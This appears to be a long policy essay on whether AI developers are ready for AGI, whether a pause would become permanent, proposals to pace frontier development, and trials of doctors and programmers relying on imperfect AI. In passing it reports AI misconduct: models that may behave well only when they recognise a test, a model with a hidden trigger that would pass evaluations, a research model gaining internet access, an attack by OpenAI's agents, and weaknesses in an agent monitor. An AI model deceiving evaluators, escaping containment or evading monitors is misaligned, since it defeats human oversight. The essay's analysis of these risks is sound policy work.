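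The index also raises doubts about whether anyone inside a company could stop a dangerous launch. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a system approached a danger threshold, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

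eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that these grades assess practices and do not certify how safely a given model performs. The judges chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it published the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Companies have objected that the index misses much of what they do. Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in 2025 that its approach to safety went well beyond what an earlier edition captured.

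That objection is partly right. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing, so a secretive company will score badly whatever it does in private. But secrecy can't explain the low grades for existential safety, since even the most open companies did badly there. A developer that is ready for AGI also has to be able to show it, so safety work that outsiders can't see counts only partly toward readiness.

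The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar situation without assigning grades. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that most risk management was still voluntary. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers deserve credit for acting without proof of danger, though they still released the models.

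### What the law requires

By late 2026, European Union and California law imposed some safety duties on AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers.

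Neither law requires companies to get a regulator's approval before training or launching a powerful model. China does require a security assessment before many chatbots open to the public, but mainly to control content. The judges for the AI Safety Index criticized Chinese companies that leave existential safety entirely to the government, calling this "complete passivity".

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more governments now have institutes that study AI safety, but responsible practice as a whole is not keeping up with the spread of AI. The institutes' knowledge helps only if they can see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the material that Anthropic redacted, and in September Amodei was still asking governments to make other developers give outside evaluators access.

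Laws on model safety would also leave much of the institutional problem unsolved. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points out that mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth could result from AI doing what its makers permit. A government could enforce every rule in the AI Act and still have no plan for either.

### Evidence that developers are improving

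The safety index doesn't cover anything after 3 June, so it leaves out some improvements. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review addresses the index's criticism in July that OpenAI should evaluate such risks before wide internal use.

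A safety case requires a developer to write down its reasoning, which lets others criticise it. But if nobody can predict how training will generalise, or tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, a safety case for AGI would lack a central part of its argument.

Outside checks have grown too. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Amodei compares to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. METR has tried out risk assessments with five companies. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR and another group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but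 METR has not verified this.

Unlike bank supervisors, METR has no legal powers and relies on the access that companies grant it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and decline individual requests for data.

The best evidence against alarm is that outside experts think the present danger is small. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk. Hubinger, who fears what later models could do, says the same of current ones. But the risk is low partly because today's models lack some of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, and developers will not be able to use that argument for AGI.

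### Whether more time would be enough

Developers are not ready for AGI, but they might become ready. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Today's models do show such failures, so researchers can study them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has a stake in this view because his company depends on AGI being safe to build, but the work that followed Betley's experiment gives it a little support. Within a year, researchers had found part of the mechanism and some easy remedies.

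*Keep The Future Human* is much more pessimistic. It argues that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an AI system deeply and reliably care about what people care about. Perfect control might not help either, because a country that believed its rival was about to control AGI would have reason to attack first. These problems are serious, but the lack of a method today doesn't prove that none exists, and rivals have limited dangerous weapons by treaty. Even this essay allows that humanity might adapt to AGI's effects on work and society, "but only with much more time".

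If developers can become ready, delaying AGI is better than launching it now or giving it up. If they never can, waiting achieves nothing, and the choice is between risking an unprepared launch and banning AGI permanently.

The evidence favours the first view, since safety research is making progress, but nobody knows whether that progress is fast enough. Knowing how much effort developers put into safety would help show whether it is. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

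## Whether a halt would be temporary, and whether slowing down would help

Waiting until developers are ready for AGI works only if the wait ends. A halt meant to last ten years could become a ban that nobody lifts, and humanity would then have given up AGI without intending to, while trying to make it safe.

How much this matters depends on how much safer the wait would make the launch. Let *P*₀ be the transition risk today, *P*₁ the risk after the wait, and *q* the chance that the halt never ends. Launching now gives a 1 − *P*₀ chance of safe AGI, and halting gives (1 − *q*)(1 − *P*₁). Halting makes safe AGI more likely as long as

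*q* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) / (1 − *P*₁)

Suppose a halt is meant to last ten years and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. A 20% risk would fall to 7%, and halting would be better as long as the chance of it becoming permanent was below 14%. A 50% risk would fall to about 17%, and the limit would be 39%. These limits are based on counting a world without AGI as a total loss. If such a world were half as good as one with safe AGI, the limit in the first case would rise to 30%.

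### How a pause could harden into a ban

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) puts the chance of a very long ban at between 10% and 50%, where a very long ban means legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Some of those bans would eventually end, so his figure isn't an estimate of *q*. Even at 50%, one in ten of those bans would have to be permanent to produce a 5% chance of never reaching AGI.

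Barnett describes three ways governments could end up with a lasting halt. They could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could start with a short pause and keep extending it. Or they could leave AI legal but add requirements until nobody can build it. He thinks roughly this happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

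He expects a pause to be extended by default. If a company has to prove that its AI is safe before it can resume training, it may never resume, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Workers who fear for their jobs would want to keep the pause, whatever its original purpose. A long pause would also be more frightening to end, because chips would keep improving and AI might advance suddenly once companies could use them.

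The point about proof is the strongest of these, but governments don't have to demand proof. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops the related work and tells the other developers, who stop too. They study the problem, add safeguards, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The thresholds would be hard to set, and a dangerous model might pass the tests, as Betley's model with a hidden marker would have done. But a pause with thresholds can end, and so can one imposed by a law that lapses unless legislators vote to renew it.

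A separate worry is that a pause now would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period in which funding and interest dry up. LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argued this in November 2026 in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, which attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause could end it, and restarting it would be difficult. Only the slow improvement of chips would then drive progress. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that humanity may never get a better chance to build it.

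Investors might well flee, but the result could be a long delay rather than a permanent halt. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, a project that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in 13 to 20 years, even if the boom never returns. However, chip progress partly depends on AI spending, which makes a permanent halt more plausible.

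Investors would also react differently to a pause they expected to end. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) describes a hypothetical halt in 2028 that people expect governments to relax in 2030, though not completely. The halt would slow progress to a fifth of its normal speed, so two years of it would delay progress by about 19 months. Companies would have some reason to keep their researchers and data centres in the meantime.

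### The case that people would start again

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, finds the fear that a halt would be permanent hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), a list of quickly written opinions, she compares people with this fear to someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people won't forget about it. She also thinks it matters far more to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much.

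Grace allows that she may be missing something, and an earlier essay of hers contains some of the best evidence against her, because it shows that a society can neglect something very valuable for a long time. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint is ordinary and lists valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

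People did return to both. These cases suggest that a halt might last decades, which is much shorter than forever but still matters a great deal to people alive now. If 2.5% of them die each year, as Bostrom assumes, just over half would be dead before a 30-year halt ended. Grace's claim that stopping too much does little harm is therefore much more convincing when future generations count.

### Three technologies that people stopped

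In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and a few kinds remained off limits. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

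The moratorium ended quickly because it was narrow, its organisers had planned the meeting that would review it, and researchers could contain the danger while they learned how large it was. A later halt that involved the public was also temporary. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for three months. The council extended the halt once, then lifted it in early 1977 after a panel of ordinary citizens recommended going ahead with extra precautions.

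**Human cloning and germline editing.** Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned human cloning. Many also ban heritable changes to embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued this technology, although it could make them more competitive and they never formally agreed to hold back.

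Bans on heritable gene editing have lasted because breaking them horrifies most people, a mistake would harm a child who never agreed to the risk, and few people lose much by obeying. Parents can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases, and doctors can edit patients' genes without changing those of their children. A ban on AGI might also last if people lost little by obeying it. If the ban allowed partial AI that supplied most of the cures and economic growth expected from AGI, there would be less pressure to lift it, though keeping it would also deprive people of less.

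**Nuclear power.** Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government suspended its plan to keep old reactors running and shut the oldest ones for three months, but they never reopened. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three open for only a few extra months. This is Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that became permanent. But Germany already had a powerful anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the moratorium mostly revived an old policy.

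China also stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima. It resumed 19 months later, in October 2012, after a safety review, and has since opened more than forty. Germany's halt became permanent. China's demand for electricity was growing fast and its government wanted the reactors, whereas Germany had other sources of power and a large, organised opposition to nuclear energy.

AI today looks more like nuclear power in China than like cloning. Companies and armies want it badly, and a country that held back could lose out to a rival. This makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, although some countries might well keep one. But a pause on AI would be harder to end than the DNA moratorium was. Biologists could resume their experiments in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. A highly capable AI might find a way out of its test environment, and a few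 years without an accident would be little evidence that a much stronger model was safe. The decision to restart would therefore depend more on judgement than on experience, which would make it easier to put off.

OpenAI has also paused work this year, but its pauses are weak evidence about whether a government ban would be temporary. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. When it restarted, frontier training had no live internet connection. These pauses show that a company can stop and start again within days. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, had a specific fault to fix, and was under pressure from competitors to restart quickly. A government that had banned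 AI over a danger nobody could measure would face none of that pressure to lift the ban.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Pacing avoids the danger of a permanent halt because development never stops. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. He changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents.

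His plan has three steps. First, every leading company gives outside evaluators access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the United States seeks an agreement with authoritarian governments. The second step may need government help because some cooperation between competitors is legally difficult.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns this into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. After developing a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it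 to make future models more capable, so that people had time to study it first.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version, a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

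The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results of its model, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
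| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the training run starts later but with better methods. A pause that covers only large training runs may therefore do little to delay dangerous capabilities.

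Even the best result in the table, five extra months, adds little safety unless safety work progresses quickly. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, five months reduce it to about 19%. If it falls by 8.3% a month, as Gan assumed, they reduce it to 13%.

The main disagreement between the two sides also depends on the speed of safety work. Amodei is counting on an extra year or two, and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland replies that this would take many years, even with AI's help, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. For Amodei's timeline to work, safety work would have to come close to halving the risk every year. If the risk halved every year, it would fall from 20% to 5% in two years and to 1% in a little over four. If it fell by only 10% a year, it would still be 16% after two years and would take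 28 years to reach 1%.

If a slowdown must last many years, the United States can't do it alone, since its lead over China is much shorter. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. In June, though, his own company had called for a worldwide agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

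They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would hold back models that reach certain levels of capability until their safeguards catch up. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, but current tests can't settle arguments over whether a model is safe enough. However, a cap slows safe and dangerous research alike, and better algorithms let a company do more within the same limit.

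Making AI safe also takes more than slowing down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to make new capabilities safe and to judge how risky they are. A slowdown without safety research only postpones the danger, and nobody knows when to start or end one without good risk estimates. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

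Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but some critics object less to the plan than to who is proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to let governments set the limits, but it doesn't make pacing a bad idea. Amodei partly addresses the objection in his second essay, where he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

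Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both of those positions but doubts Amodei's broader strategy of leading by example. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have influence, but doing so pushes competitors to go faster. Mowshowitz doesn't think the influence justifies speeding up competitors, because he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

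### Whether one company should stop alone

In autumn 2026, some people who feared AI wanted each company to stop immediately, whatever its competitors did, and its safety-minded employees to resign. The writer Scott Alexander called this "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" and argued against it. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. Expensive precautions, he argues, are easier for a company that has a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up, and closer competition would lead everyone to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has little to gain from stopping now. (A company called Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

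Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research and defines the pause to suit its own teams. Staff move to alignment or product work instead of losing their jobs. If no one else stops, the company starts training again.

This answers much of Decker's objection, since the company risks part of its lead for a limited time, not its whole future. Alexander's side could reply that a promise to stop if others do would achieve the same thing without risking the lead. But Irving doubts that such promises are easier to get. A company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A pause that has already begun is easier for others to see and copy.

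No one has tried it in this form. Anthropic's six-week delay comes closest, but it didn't depend on what anyone else did, and research continued. Research could also continue under the pause Irving would accept, which covers only frontier training runs. If Lifland's estimate is right, such a pause would hardly slow the company down. It might still persuade others to join, which is its main purpose, but a competitor could reasonably question how much the company had given up.

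### Less careful rivals

Any partial slowdown can hand the lead to people who care less about safety. Critics of pausing have warned since 2023 that the least cautious researchers would move to countries without restrictions, or work in secret on computers abroad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists this as one of the ways a pause can fail. Others include a national security exemption that would push AI work into the military, and an international agreement that some countries break.

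How much this should worry the United States depends on its lead over China. That lead may be only months of research progress, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power. Computing power matters more as AI takes over more of the research, because chips then do researchers' work as well as run experiments. Under the rule Cotra uses, nine times the computing power for experiments makes discovery three times as fast if both countries have equally good researchers. If AI did all the research, discovery could be nine times as fast. The United States could then slow down for a while and still catch up.

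Parrack considers what could go wrong, including the failure of export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, and the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies compete. Chinese pooling would greatly shrink the American advantage. If four American companies shared the country's chips equally, each would have just over twice as many as a unified Chinese project. The argument supports slowing down by months, or perhaps a year or two while the chip advantage lasts, but not waiting several decades, which would need an agreement with China.

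### Pausing too early

Bostrom also warns that people might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help. This argument was good in 2023 but is weaker now that models can carry out cyberattacks and are speeding up research. *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP* counters that stopping takes time, so people who wait for the perfect moment will overshoot it, and that a first pause would make a second easier by showing that pausing is possible. The DNA moratorium gives the second point some support, since biologists accepted years of safety rules afterward.

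Critics also argued that a pause would hold back alignment researchers, who learn by testing their ideas on real models and would be left studying weak ones. Before 2020 they had nothing like a general AI to study and worked mostly on theory, much of which turned out to be of little use. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers haven't come close to explaining, so they would have plenty to study during a pause, at least for a few years. Eventually they might run out of useful experiments on existing models, which is a reason to prefer slow progress to a very long stop.

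### Stored-up computing power

A pause on training wouldn't stop engineers from making better chips. When the pause ended, companies could use years of improvements at once, and AI might advance in one jump instead of many small steps. Small steps are safer because developers can find and fix problems in one model before building a stronger one.

The jump grows with the length of the pause. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it rises by 15% in six months, about 74% in two years, 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. The objection is therefore weak against a pause of a few months and serious against one of a decade, although companies that kept buying chips during a short pause would add to the jump. Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the limit on training in stages, but they would have to resist companies that wanted the limit removed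 at once and a public that might not want it raised at all.

### What enforcement would take

Barnett's most serious objection is that a long ban might require a world government with the powers of a police state. He notes that countries can't even get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Enforcement would also get harder every year. By one estimate he cites, training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost only around $1 million in 2023. If a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary hardware progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms improve too, often through small experiments and published papers, so governments might have to control the spread of ideas as well as hardware. A regime that could do that might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be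 an existential catastrophe.

Grace's 2022 essay has a partial answer. Countries often hold back without a world government, as they have with human cloning, and they have kept nuclear weapons from spreading to most of the world. With nuclear testing, governments banned what they could detect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad.

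Frontier AI is still fairly easy to detect because training it takes enormous data centres and advanced chips that few companies can make. A pause of a few years could rely on inspecting these data centres and chips. A ban of many decades would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, which would need the kind of surveillance Barnett fears.

This also weakens his case that a ban would be permanent. A ban without a police state would probably fail once AGI became cheap enough to build in secret. The people who built it would be hiding from inspectors, with no outside evaluators and little reason to spend time on safety. So a long, poorly enforced ban is more likely to result in humanity reaching AGI unprepared than in humanity never reaching it.

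## What experiments show about people using imperfect AI

A pause or ban on AGI would leave people using the AI they already have, which critics of careless use say is also dangerous. Researchers have tested this claim in trials, mostly with doctors. People follow bad advice from AI, even after training in how to question it. But they also ignore good advice, and in Swedish breast screening, AI helped radiologists find more cancers with less work.

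### How a tool that is usually right does harm

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 out of 100 patients correctly. She then gets an AI tool that diagnoses 95 of them correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she always copies its answer, 19 patients she would have misdiagnosed get the right diagnosis, and four she would have diagnosed correctly get a wrong one. Her patients are much better off on average, but those four would have been better off without AI, and she can protect them only by checking the tool's answers.

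People find it hard to keep checking when 19 out of 20 checks find nothing wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation studies in aviation, medicine and the military traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. Chatbots may add to the problem by presenting wrong answers as fluently as right ones, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, found no study that tested this directly.

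The doctor's skill may also fade as she practises less, which would make the tool's errors harder for her to catch. And a tool that is accurate on average can still be less accurate than she is on some kinds of cases. If it gets only 60% of unusual cases right and she would get 70%, she will get more of them wrong by trusting it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The most direct test is a randomised trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

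Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who saw the original advice. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the misled doctors lost about 28 points on each case with a planted error. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without it. Sánchez points out that the trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it.

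Experience only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Real screening tools make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows how easily radiologists can be misled, but not how often it happens in a clinic.

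An AI tool can mislead people by flagging nothing. In a small study that Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

People also take bad advice from each other. When researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it did about equal damage. But a popular AI model can mislead more people than a mistaken expert does, because it can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors rather than a few colleagues.

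The harm can be small when the AI is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted its error and did worse as a result in only 12 of those 120.

### Errors that come with references

Many AI tools now cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an open model. The doctors judged whether the citations supported the answer and could then change their own answers.

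The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, and only one of the 46 did worse. Citations also helped indicate whether the AI was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions when the doctors judged that at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% when none did.

When the AI gave a wrong answer and its citations seemed to support it, doctors who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases. When the citations to a wrong answer looked irrelevant, they did so in only 2 of 25. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, someone who checks only whether a reference seems to fit will miss the errors that look well supported.

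### When people ignore good advice

In the same study, doctors also made the less familiar mistake of rejecting correct advice from the AI. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI could have corrected them, and gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. From the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, the AI was correct in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time than by using their judgement.

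Doctors using GPT-4 had a similar problem. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors complex written cases and let half of them use the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

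Later trials had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 for treatment decisions scored higher than doctors without it, but took longer. AI also improved doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

Members of the public have even more trouble getting good advice out of a chatbot. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do about it, such as going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3) and others to use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the results:

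| | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using a chatbot | under 35% | about 44% |

People using other methods named the condition more than 40% of the time, so the chatbot users did worse than those without one.

Users often didn't know what information the chatbot needed and couldn't tell the good parts of its advice from the bad, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Some ignored a correct diagnosis, and blind trust explains little of the problem. Small differences in wording also mattered a great deal. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache",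 and the model suggested resting in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient.

The volunteers were acting out a script, and people who are actually ill would know more about their symptoms and care more about the answer. Even so, the trial shows that a chatbot's high score on a medical exam is a poor predictor of how well it will work with untrained users.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths, but still did some procedures without it. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, each of whom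 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

It was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. More of the patients were men after AI arrived, but that should have raised the detection rate, because adenomas are more common in men. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after, so the doctors may have been missing mainly the less serious growths.

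A larger study from Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. Less experienced doctors found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment their rate in the third period was no different from their rate in the first. A three-year study of 53 doctors, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no decline in doctors' performance in procedures done without AI, and the doctors with the best detection rates kept improving.

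Both the Polish and the Norwegian results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted procedures, and may have become less watchful without losing any ability. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears some time after doctors stop using the AI.

Even if the Polish drop is real, AI could still leave patients better off. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. If detection rises by eight percentage points when AI is on and falls by six when it is off, patients gain overall as long as doctors use it in more than 43% of procedures, so a hospital that bought the tool but used it only occasionally would do harm.

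The evidence that experienced people permanently lose skills is weak. But nobody in the Polish or Norwegian study had learned the job with AI from the start. Even the least experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so we can infer little from these results about people who never acquire the skill.

### Developers who felt faster

People also misjudge how much AI is helping them. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor called Cursor. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut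 the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown has probably disappeared. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten who returned from the first study and by 4% for the rest, although the true effect in both groups could have been zero. METR thinks the real benefit is larger, because many programmers were unwilling to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks for the same reason.

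The misjudgement may well have persisted after the slowdown ended. METR already considered it the sturdier finding in August 2025. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but METR gives reasons to doubt answers of this size. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. The same doubt applies to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves. People who can't tell whether AI is saving them time may also not notice when it is making their work worse.

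### Why breast screening went well

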